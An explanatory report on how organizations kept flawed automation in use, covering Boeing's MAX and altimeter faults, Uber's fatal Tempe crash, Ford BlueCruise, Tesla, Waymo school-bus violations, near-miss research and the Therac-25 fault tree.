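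In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. The Justice Department then reached a new agreement without a guilty plea, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. In November 2025 the judge criticized the new agreement but dismissed the charge at the department's request, over the objections of many victims' families. The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the FAA, so no criminal court has decided whether the design or the assumption about pilots was negligent.

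### A later request to rely on pilots

Boeing later asked the FAA to certify another MAX model with a known fault. The heater that keeps ice off the engine inlets can overheat them if it runs for more than about five minutes in dry air, and an inlet could then break apart. In August 2023 the FAA ordered pilots of the existing models to switch the heater off before the inlets overheat. Boeing then applied for a temporary exemption so it could deliver the smaller MAX 7 with the same heater while it worked on a permanent fix.

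No airline had reported an inlet failing this way, and switching off a heater is much simpler than diagnosing MCAS. But the safeguard again relied on pilots remembering an instruction, possibly at a busy moment. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight and brought new scrutiny from Congress. The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

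## Automated driving with known limits: Uber in 2018 and later cases

Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to step in when its automation failed, but its self-driving car was a prototype that the company expected to make mistakes. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

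### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its classification and past positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were. If it changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions and started again.

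The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
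| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Traveling along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognized, braking suppressed for one second |
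| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout her crossing, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions it needed to predict her path.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

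The delay alone may have made little difference. The NTSB's figures imply that the car was about 73 feet away when the software recognized the emergency. Uber had limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, the car would still have been going more than 30 mph at impact even if it had braked immediately. If the braking had reached its permitted maximum at once, the car would have slowed to about 18 mph and arrived nearly half a second later. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second.

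The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have given her that time. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walking speed and direction. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organization, tested a standard XC90 on a track, the car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

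Uber had switched off this braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

### From two people to one

Uber knew that people crossed the street mid-block. Its operators encountered them routinely, and Uber had trained operators to watch for them by using motorized dummies on a closed course. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Relying on an operator to handle this hazard was a defensible way to test a prototype, provided that the operator was watching the road.

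Until the fall of 2017, each car carried one person behind the wheel and another who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Few operators would have watched television with a second person in the car.

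The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a personal phone throughout the trip. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the driving time, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

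Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, of whom it fired nine and retrained nine. With so few checks, it probably missed others. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in the garage that showed a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator, who had driven the route 73 times and earned an award for her performance in late 2017.

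Uber punished the operators it caught using phones but did not find out how common the problem was, and nobody had the specific job of doing so. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety management without experience in it. Phone use was not a case of normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense, which would have required Uber to study the practice and judge it acceptable.

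The NTSB also blamed automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to automation that seldom fails. Complacency can explain why an operator's attention wanders, but it is a weaker explanation for why an operator would start a television show before leaving the garage.

### Rules in Arizona and elsewhere

Arizona asked very little of companies testing automated cars. A 2015 order by the governor required only that somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct it if necessary. An order issued less than three weeks before the crash required companies to submit a safety statement if their cars had nobody inside. Uber's cars had an operator inside, so Uber did not have to submit a statement.

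States traditionally supervise drivers, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles. Neither checked whether Uber's operator and software were safe together. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving. It also didn't require cars to have emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching off the Volvo's. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require or assess them. By late 2019 it had received 16 reports, while 62 companies held permits to test in California.

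Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing. But when the NTSB published its report 20 months later, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. Pennsylvania responded more usefully. For cars tested above 25 mph, its July 2018 guidance asked for either a second person in the car or extra training, and all six developers testing there used two people. However, the permit was voluntary, so a less cautious company could have ignored it.

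Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away. It had removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on, and changed the software to retain an object's past positions and allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph. In December 2020, before the changes had been tested for long, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving group to another developer, Aurora.

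### The prosecution of the operator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's inadequate oversight. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

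Prosecutors pursued only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case against Vasquez was fairly strong, because she knew the phone rule and probably had time to prevent the crash. But her conviction did not address why Uber had left one person to monitor an unfinished system after catching 18 others with their phones. The French appeal court that convicted Airbus and Air France ruled that the pilots' mistakes did not excuse the companies, but no Arizona jury considered a similar argument about Uber.

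The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Elish told MIT Technology Review that safety drivers have little influence over design but bear the worst consequences when it fails. The term only partly fits Vasquez, who had no say in the braking rules or the staffing but did choose to use the phone.

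In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) argue that safety analysis should identify, before any crash, who is responsible for each task, and that existing practice may miss some of these responsibilities. At Uber, analysts could have used this approach to ask who was making sure that the operator watched the road.

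### Macrae's reanalysis

Macrae, who studies risk at Nottingham University Business School, used the crash to develop a general account of how autonomous systems fail. Macrae analyzed 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber (including its safety reviews) and 23 press reports. Macrae labeled everything in each document that seemed relevant to the crash, then repeatedly compared the labels and combined them into broader patterns. Finally, Macrae compared these patterns with existing theories, including those of Turner, Perrow, Reason and Vaughan.

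The result is 24 patterns in five domains of risk:

- **Structural:** failures spread because parts of the system depend on one another. The changing classifications prevented a correct prediction, which delayed the recognition of an emergency.
- **Organizational:** the company lacks the people or procedures to catch errors. Uber had no safety manager and had removed the second person.
- **Technological:** the equipment's design limits what it can do safely, as the braking rules did.
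- **Epistemic:** people do not learn what they need to know about the system. Operators kept meeting pedestrians in mid-block, but Uber did not adapt the software.
- **Cultural:** shared beliefs and priorities draw attention away from danger. Uber assumed that one person could stay alert for hours.

One decision can belong to several domains. The domains are useful mainly because they lead investigators to look beyond the operator and the code, although the NTSB had already done much of that.

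According to press reports cited by Macrae, Uber wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and managers hoped to impress a new chief executive on a test ride. In November 2017 they set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later the group removed the emergency braking. The NTSB gives only Uber's explanation, that it feared false alarms. Uber may have had both commercial and safety reasons, since passengers dislike needless braking and it can also cause a rear-end collision.

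Other reports describe warnings before the crash. One test car drove on a sidewalk and another nearly hit a car in the next lane, but nobody reviewed these events for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them. The manager thought the fleet was producing more incidents than staff could analyze, and a few days before the crash recommended sharing safety data more widely. Employees could not halt testing if they thought it was unsafe. If these accounts are accurate, Uber's problems went beyond one inattentive operator.

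Some press reports are hard to reconcile with the official record. According to one, a car was damaged almost every other day in the month before the crash, or about 15 times. The NTSB counted only 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. The press figure may include minor damage and manual driving. Another report said that operators had to take over every one to three miles, which seems unlikely to make them inattentive. On the night of the crash, though, the car had driven for 19 minutes without the operator having to take over, so a familiar route may have seemed much safer than the fleet's average.

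Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single, heavily reported case. The framework cannot show which of the 24 patterns mattered most, or whether safer developers had fewer of them.

### Hands-free driving in Ford cars

When a company sells automation to the public, the operators are customers whom it does not train and cannot discipline. Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on mapped highways, and drivers can take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary cars at night, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked before impact, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

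Ford had made a similar compromise to Uber's. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving, because at long range they can mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car. Ford worried that unnecessary sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph limit. The separate emergency braking system could respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect current technology to do so reliably in conditions like these.

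Ford therefore knew of a limit that its customers could not learn from the manual. Telling them might not have prevented either crash, because the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

Ford's main safeguard was a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and triggered an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If half a second was enough, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.5 seconds and watch the road only 10% of the time without triggering an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel almost 500 feet each time the driver looked away. The camera could not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at a phone held in front of it. The San Antonio driver got two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash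 but did not respond to the stopped car, according to CarComplaints' *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

The Philadelphia car was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB criticized Ford for allowing this speed and for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. Enforcing the limit would also have allowed the cruise control to brake for stationary vehicles, which it is permitted to do below 65 mph.

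The NTSB had identified the general problem well before these crashes. It found that overreliance on Tesla's Autopilot contributed to crashes in 2016 and 2018, and in 2017 it asked six manufacturers to monitor drivers' attention better. In 2026 it asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use, and control speed more strictly. These requests cover new vehicles and would not change cars already on the road.

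Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one driver was drunk, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. The company also said its systems do not replace the driver's attention and judgment. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday. NHTSA was investigating BlueCruise separately. The NTSB found that manufacturers learn of some crashes late and that their reports to NHTSA are probably incomplete, so it is hard to tell whether hands-free driving has made crashes more or less common.

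### Tesla's recall

Tesla has tried to fix a similar problem with more warnings. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and sent them software with extra alerts and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, after crashes involving updated cars. The agency noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In October 2025 it also began investigating reports that cars using Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes.

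Tesla says that drivers must supervise both systems, and it publishes figures showing many more miles between crashes with Autopilot than the national average. The comparison is biased in Tesla's favor because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and because Tesla's cars are newer than average. It also cannot show whether the recall made drivers more attentive.

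### Waymo, school buses and remote assistants

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a request for guidance to a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and responds. The assistant does not steer the car or watch it continuously, so long hours of monitoring are less of a problem than they were for Uber's operator. But the assistant has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly and remotely.

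In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further violations after the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, but Waymo had refused, and it kept operating near school buses while it worked on a better fix.

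Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt, and its published data show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance. That is strong evidence of its overall safety, but little evidence of how safely its cars behave around school buses. A car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of it, much as A330 crews repeatedly lost their speed readings and landed safely.

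In one of the Austin cases, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Better software would not have been enough to prevent this, because the automation had already been cautious and the car proceeded on a single mistaken answer.

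## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Waymo kept its cars driving near school buses while it worked on a better fix. Most of the organizations in the earlier cases also kept their automation in use after someone had recorded a fault. The table compares the seven cases. The Boeing 737 has two rows because the altimeter fault and MCAS had different histories.

| Case | Anomaly | Who had it on record | How they classed it | What operators had instead of a repair | Boundary that mattered most |
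|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-altitude warning, United States | Nuisance alerts from a system working as specified | NTSB and FAA | A problem with controllers' responses | A rule to use their own judgment; areas with the alarm switched off | Investigator and service provider |
| Low-altitude warning, Deltasky | Alerts on almost every approach | Controllers and managers, within weeks of launch | Before launch, a minor feature of a larger purchase | Nothing, because managers removed the alarm | Service provider and manufacturer |
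| Washington Metro | Track circuits that failed to detect trains | WMATA's engineers, from 2005; Alstom | In the control center, a minor alarm | Nothing for train operators; a new test for technicians, poorly publicized | Engineering and maintenance departments within WMATA |
| Buncefield | A gauge that stuck; a switch that a lowered lever disabled | Gauge: supervisors and Motherwell. Lever: TAV | Gauge: a routine repair. Lever: no classification | Freeing the gauge themselves; an alarm clock | Depot, maintenance contractor and switch maker |
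| Air France 447 | Speed probes that iced up | Airbus and Air France | "Major", the second-lowest of four classes | A memorized procedure; a simulator exercise at low altitude | Manufacturer and regulator |
| Boeing 737 altimeter | One wrong height reading could trigger the landing mode | Boeing, by 2004; airlines knew only of the wrong readings | Boeing: not a safety problem. Airlines: maintenance | Ordinary monitoring of their instruments | Manufacturer and airlines |
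| Boeing 737 MAX | One wrong sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly | Boeing, as a possibility; the FAA and airlines after the first crash | "Major" | A procedure for a runaway stabilizer; later, a directive | Manufacturer and regulator |
| Uber | Software that predicted mid-block crossings badly | Uber | An expected limit of a prototype | The job of watching the road; a ban on phones | Developer and state government |

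Each organization had its fault on record but lacked a different piece of knowledge about it. Turkish Airlines' mechanics knew that altimeters gave wrong readings, but not that one wrong reading could cut the engines to idle in flight. WMATA's engineers knew that a track circuit could fail to detect a train, but not why. Airbus understood how ice affected the probes but misjudged how crews would respond. A general instruction to act on known faults would therefore have been of little use.

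Deltasky is the exception, since its managers got rid of the faulty alarm within a month. They could do so because their controllers had always worked without one before. Metrorail cannot run trains without some way of detecting them, and an airline cannot fly an A330 without speed probes, so they had to choose between a repair, a stopgap and stopping the service. Deltasky's managers probably also acted sooner because the alarm annoyed controllers all day, whereas the faulty track circuit at Rosslyn apparently went unnoticed for years.

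### How a fault stays in use

Several of these faults went to maintenance departments, which close a job when the device works again. Turkish Airlines' mechanics kept working on the altimeters, and Motherwell's technicians kept freeing the gauge at Buncefield. On Westrum's scale, these were local fixes, limited to the faulty device. That is the right response to most faults, because holding a safety review for every corroded antenna would leave an airline little time for other work. But nobody was responsible for asking what the automation would do if the device gave a wrong reading before the next repair.

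Other organizations used a procedure to compensate for the fault. An instruction is cheap and can reach every crew within days, while engineers design new parts. But once a procedure exists, a manufacturer can count the hazard as controlled, and it then has less reason to hurry the repair or check whether operators follow the procedure. Airbus and Boeing both relied on pilots' responses in this way. Uber had better evidence than either that its safeguard was failing, because it had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

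The same thing happens in hospitals. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers. Nurses had long complained that the pumps were hard to program, and a research institute issued an alert about programming errors. In February 2000, a woman who had just given birth died after one of the pumps gave her four times the lethal dose of morphine. The manufacturer allegedly told a reporter that the pump was safe if used as directed, and the lawsuits focused on the nurse and the hospital. Estimates of the deaths from such programming errors range from 65 to 650.

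A fault can also persist because each party thinks someone else is responsible for fixing it. At a steel plant in the same review, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working, and the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. The two departments shared a manager only many levels up. The second Metro crew at Fort Totten similarly left the flickering track block alone, assuming the first crew would deal with it.

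Finally, other work can take priority over fixing a known fault. Deltasky needed a radar system that did not break down every day, and Metro's maintenance staff felt pressure to keep trains moving. Scheduling a repair can have the same effect as giving it low priority, because the fault then seems to have been dealt with. WMATA had planned to replace the faulty modules in the week of the crash. Air France was already replacing its probes, and Boeing had put off correcting the disagree alert until a software update in 2020.

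Most of the faults persisted for more than one of these reasons. None of these reasons adequately explains the padlock at Buncefield or MCAS before the Lion Air crash. In both cases the manufacturer had not told its customers about the weakness, so they had no opportunity to tolerate or object to it.

### Rozzi's precursors outside air traffic control

Rozzi derived three precursors from one type of alarm: an organization's assumptions about its automation, its capability to handle problems, and its control over what the manufacturer delivers. The other cases can test only loosely whether these precursors apply more widely, because nobody specified beforehand what would count as a case not fitting them.

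Of the organizational causes, mistaken assumptions about operators fit the most cases. Airbus assumed that crews would recognize false speed readings, Boeing that pilots would respond to MCAS in about four seconds, and Uber that one person could watch the road for hours. Rozzi also argues that a problem that looks simple to front-line staff can become ambiguous and disputed higher up in the organization. For example, mechanics blamed the altimeter fault on damp antennas, while Boeing's analysts treated it as a rare event that pilots could handle.

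However, Rozzi's framework describes the service provider, whereas the manufacturers made the most damaging assumptions in the aircraft cases. Another difficulty is that all automation depends on some assumption about its users, so an investigator can nearly always find a mistaken one after an accident. Asking whether the organization checked its assumption is more informative. Alphasky had controllers judge the alerts from real flights before it let anyone rely on the alarm. Airbus and Air France had reports from crews who had lost their speed readings, but did not use those reports well enough to discover that the procedure was failing.

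The Metro case only partly fits the precursor. WMATA was wrong to treat a train's disappearance from the detection system as a minor alarm, but its engineers had understood the danger four years before the crash.

WMATA's problem was closer to a loss of capability. Alphasky has software that replays an incident from above and from the side, with the radio conversations and the alarm's warnings. WMATA's engineers had built a comparable tool, the program that searched old records for trains that had disappeared, but then handed it to a department that apparently stopped using it. This supports the expert panel's view that a provider needs a permanent team as well as tools. At Buncefield, the company legally responsible for the depot had no employees of its own. But a lack of capability cannot explain the decisions of Airbus and Boeing, which knew their own aircraft better than anyone else.

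Control over the manufacturer is relevant in only some of the cases. It mattered at Buncefield, where the depot relied on Motherwell to supply the right switch, but not at Uber, which wrote its own software. It also does not apply to MCAS, since an airline could not write a requirement for a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. Rozzi's advice is useful to a buyer whose supplier is ignorant or careless, as Deltasky's was, but even a competent buyer can fail if the supplier withholds information.

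The framework also leaves out the regulator. This omission was easy to overlook in the American study because the FAA both regulated and provided air traffic control. In other cases, regulation was often the weak point. Metrorail's overseers could not compel Metrorail to do anything, Arizona asked Uber for almost nothing, and the FAA and EASA relied on manufacturers' judgments about how pilots would behave. To cover these cases, the framework would need a fourth precursor: whether somebody outside the provider and manufacturer can obtain the relevant information and order a change.

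### Studies of many events

The seven cases all have well-documented organizational causes, so they cannot show how common such causes are. Four studies of larger samples provide a little evidence on that question.

Read, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *What is going on?*, analyzed 16 official reports on aviation accidents and incidents that involved automation. They used AcciMap, a method based on Rasmussen's work, in which the analyst places each contributing factor at a level of the system, from equipment and front-line staff up to regulators and government, and draws the links between them. The most frequent factors concerned:

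- situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was happening;
- compliance with procedures, and unsafe acts;
- judgment and decision making;
- the design of the automation;
- organizational policies and procedures for using the automation.

The first three factors on the list usually contributed to what operators noticed, decided and did. Only the last is plainly organizational, and the list does not include dealings between companies. Read and colleagues recommend better design. The scarcity of organizational factors on the list may mean that organizational precursors are less common than the seven cases suggest, or that official reports describe cockpits in more detail than offices.

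Salmon, Hulme and Walker's broader review of AcciMap studies makes it harder to separate operators' failures from those of organizations. It found that the same general factors recur in major accidents across industries, and that factors once associated only with front-line operators, such as poor judgment, occur at several levels. In 2004, for example, Boeing misjudged the altimeter fault as not being a safety problem. Some of the similarity between industries may come from the method, though, because broad labels such as "judgment" or "communication" fit something in almost any accident.

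Sheridan and Nadler, working for the US Department of Transportation on a NASA project, summarized a wider range of events. Of the 38 events (37 according to their abstract), 20 involved aircraft, six involved other vehicles or spacecraft, five involved industrial plants and seven involved other systems. They judged whether each event arose from design, procedures, management or training, and marked more than one cause for about three-quarters of the events and all four for Three Mile Island.

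This is reasonable evidence that a single explanation is seldom enough, but it doesn't show how often each cause occurs. Sheridan and Nadler took many of the events from books about memorable design failures, and the events include a confusing ballot paper and the remote controls of video recorders. The causes are also one author's judgments, based on other people's accounts. The pump and steel plant cases are unusually useful because most of the summaries are too short to establish who knew about a fault beforehand.

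The most relevant evidence on relations between companies comes from Norway's offshore oil and gas industry. In *The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents*, Milch and Laumann started with 50 investigation reports from 2006 to 2016 and kept the 22 in which something at the interface between companies had contributed to the incident. Eight of these incidents, including gas leaks and losses of well control, could have become major accidents. The other 14 threatened or injured individual workers. Milch and Laumann coded the reports line by line, staying close to the wording, and grouped the codes into four themes.

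| Problem between companies | Reports, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Poor arrangements for making sure that people were competent | 17 |
| Breakdowns in communication | 16 |
| Unclear roles and responsibilities | 12 |
| Poor quality control | 12 |

Milch and Laumann selected reports that contained such problems, so these counts do not show how common the problems are offshore. Even the figure of 22 out of 50 could be too low, because they excluded reports that gave too little detail about relations between companies, and because the regulator's method of investigation does not involve looking specifically for these problems.

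Several of the incidents involved known faults. The table counts six reports in which companies failed to pass on experience, but the text lists eight. In one, vibration ruptured a pipe and released oil or gas. The valve supplier's workshop and several of the operating company's units already knew that reversing this type of valve helped, but nobody told the contractor designing the plant or the supplier's engineering department. The contractor said it heard about problems in service only when they involved a guarantee. In another, the manufacturer and the supplier of a rented lifting device had both issued safety notices, but these did not reach the people using it.

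Two oil spills, in 2007 and 2008, resemble the padlock case at Buncefield even more closely. In both, a loading hose ruptured after a manufacturer changed a part in a coupling without documenting the change. A different contractor explained its lack of checks by saying that it had no expertise in cutting into pipes in service, so it trusted a subcontractor that had done good work before. Deltasky might have given much the same explanation.

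Milch and Laumann also found that confusion about responsibilities was as much a problem between units of the same company, particularly the largest operator, as between companies. The Metro case is similar, since WMATA employed both the engineers and the technicians. A company that brings contracted work back in-house may therefore still lose the same information between two of its own departments.

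### Near-misses and the tolerance of risk

None of these studies explains why people who do hear about a fault sometimes become less worried by it. The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley proposed an answer based on near-misses, which they define as events in which luck helped to avert a failure. In their 2008 paper, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Ratings were about as high after a near-miss as after a success, but differed significantly after a failure.

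A second set of experiments tested whether near-misses change what people do next. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about near-misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

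Some reassurance after a harmless event is reasonable, but people go wrong when they treat a modest reduction in risk as proof of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks a fault is equally likely to cause disaster once in ten occurrences or once in a thousand. After one harmless occurrence, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to about 47%. After 14, the number of times the gauge stuck at Buncefield, it falls to about 19%. The chance of disaster the next time the fault occurs is still about 2%, which is far too high for a fault that recurs every week.

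Pilots also seem to make the mistake of treating close calls much like safe flights. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports a study in which 142 pilots did so when they read stories about colleagues without instrument qualifications who took off in doubtful weather. The stories began identically and differed in how the flights ended.

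The way a near-miss is described can change how much risk people take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied why people prepare badly for known hazards such as hurricanes. As Dillon explains in *Close encounters*, people who see a near-miss as a disaster they avoided tend to take more risk, while information about how it almost caused harm counteracts this. By that reasoning, a summary of the A330 incidents would worry an airline's managers more if it mentioned the unused emergency procedure as well as the safe landings.

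Airlines' records suggest that an event's classification also affects whether airlines learn from it. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, with Dillon and Tinsley. Airlines learned from near-misses when they belonged to a recognized category that had already caused accidents. The altimeter fault fits this pattern. Before 2009, Boeing had seen the landing mode come on early, but the FAA ordered a fix for the older aircraft only after the Amsterdam crash.

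Even good data on near-misses can be hard to interpret. One month of surveillance data from four airports recorded situations in which aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, including 21 at Atlanta and six at Minneapolis. Georgetown University describes them as 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but its own figures give Atlanta a slightly lower rate, about 8.3 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft compared with 9.3 at Minneapolis. Memphis had only five, but its rate was about 30. The researchers ask whether an airport with more close calls is more dangerous or has staff who are better at handling aircraft close together, which the rates alone cannot show.

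These findings probably explain part of the tolerance in the seven cases. Buncefield's supervisors had freed the gauge many times without a spill, and the FAA's reviewers had seen hundreds of close encounters end harmlessly. But the two emergency stops at Rosslyn alarmed the engineers who learned of them, and the near-overflow in 2003 alarmed the staff at Buncefield. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* says that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat such events as warnings. At both Rosslyn and Buncefield, the people who recognized the warning could not get the rest of the organization to act on it for long. The experiments do not reproduce that problem, because participants receive the information directly and make the decision themselves.

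They also leave out money and authority. Tinsley has since written that a failure to learn from near-misses can result from dysfunctional leadership as well as ordinary psychology. Boeing's choice of a single sensor for MCAS needs an explanation of this kind. An engineer questioned the design before the MAX had carried passengers, so there had been no harmless failures in service to reassure anyone.

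## What the risk assessments left out

Boeing kept a single sensor for MCAS because it assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly. Other manufacturers have made similar assumptions. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made several about the Therac-25, its computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. AECL had estimated the probability of one dangerous computer error at 1 in 100 billion.

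According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed them in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could get little information about AECL's management and had to infer much of it from correspondence.

### A fault tree without the software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger and fired it at a target. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, a patient could receive a huge dose in less than a second.

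The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the setup was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had developed the software over several years, partly from routines written for older machines.

In March 1983 AECL analyzed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report.

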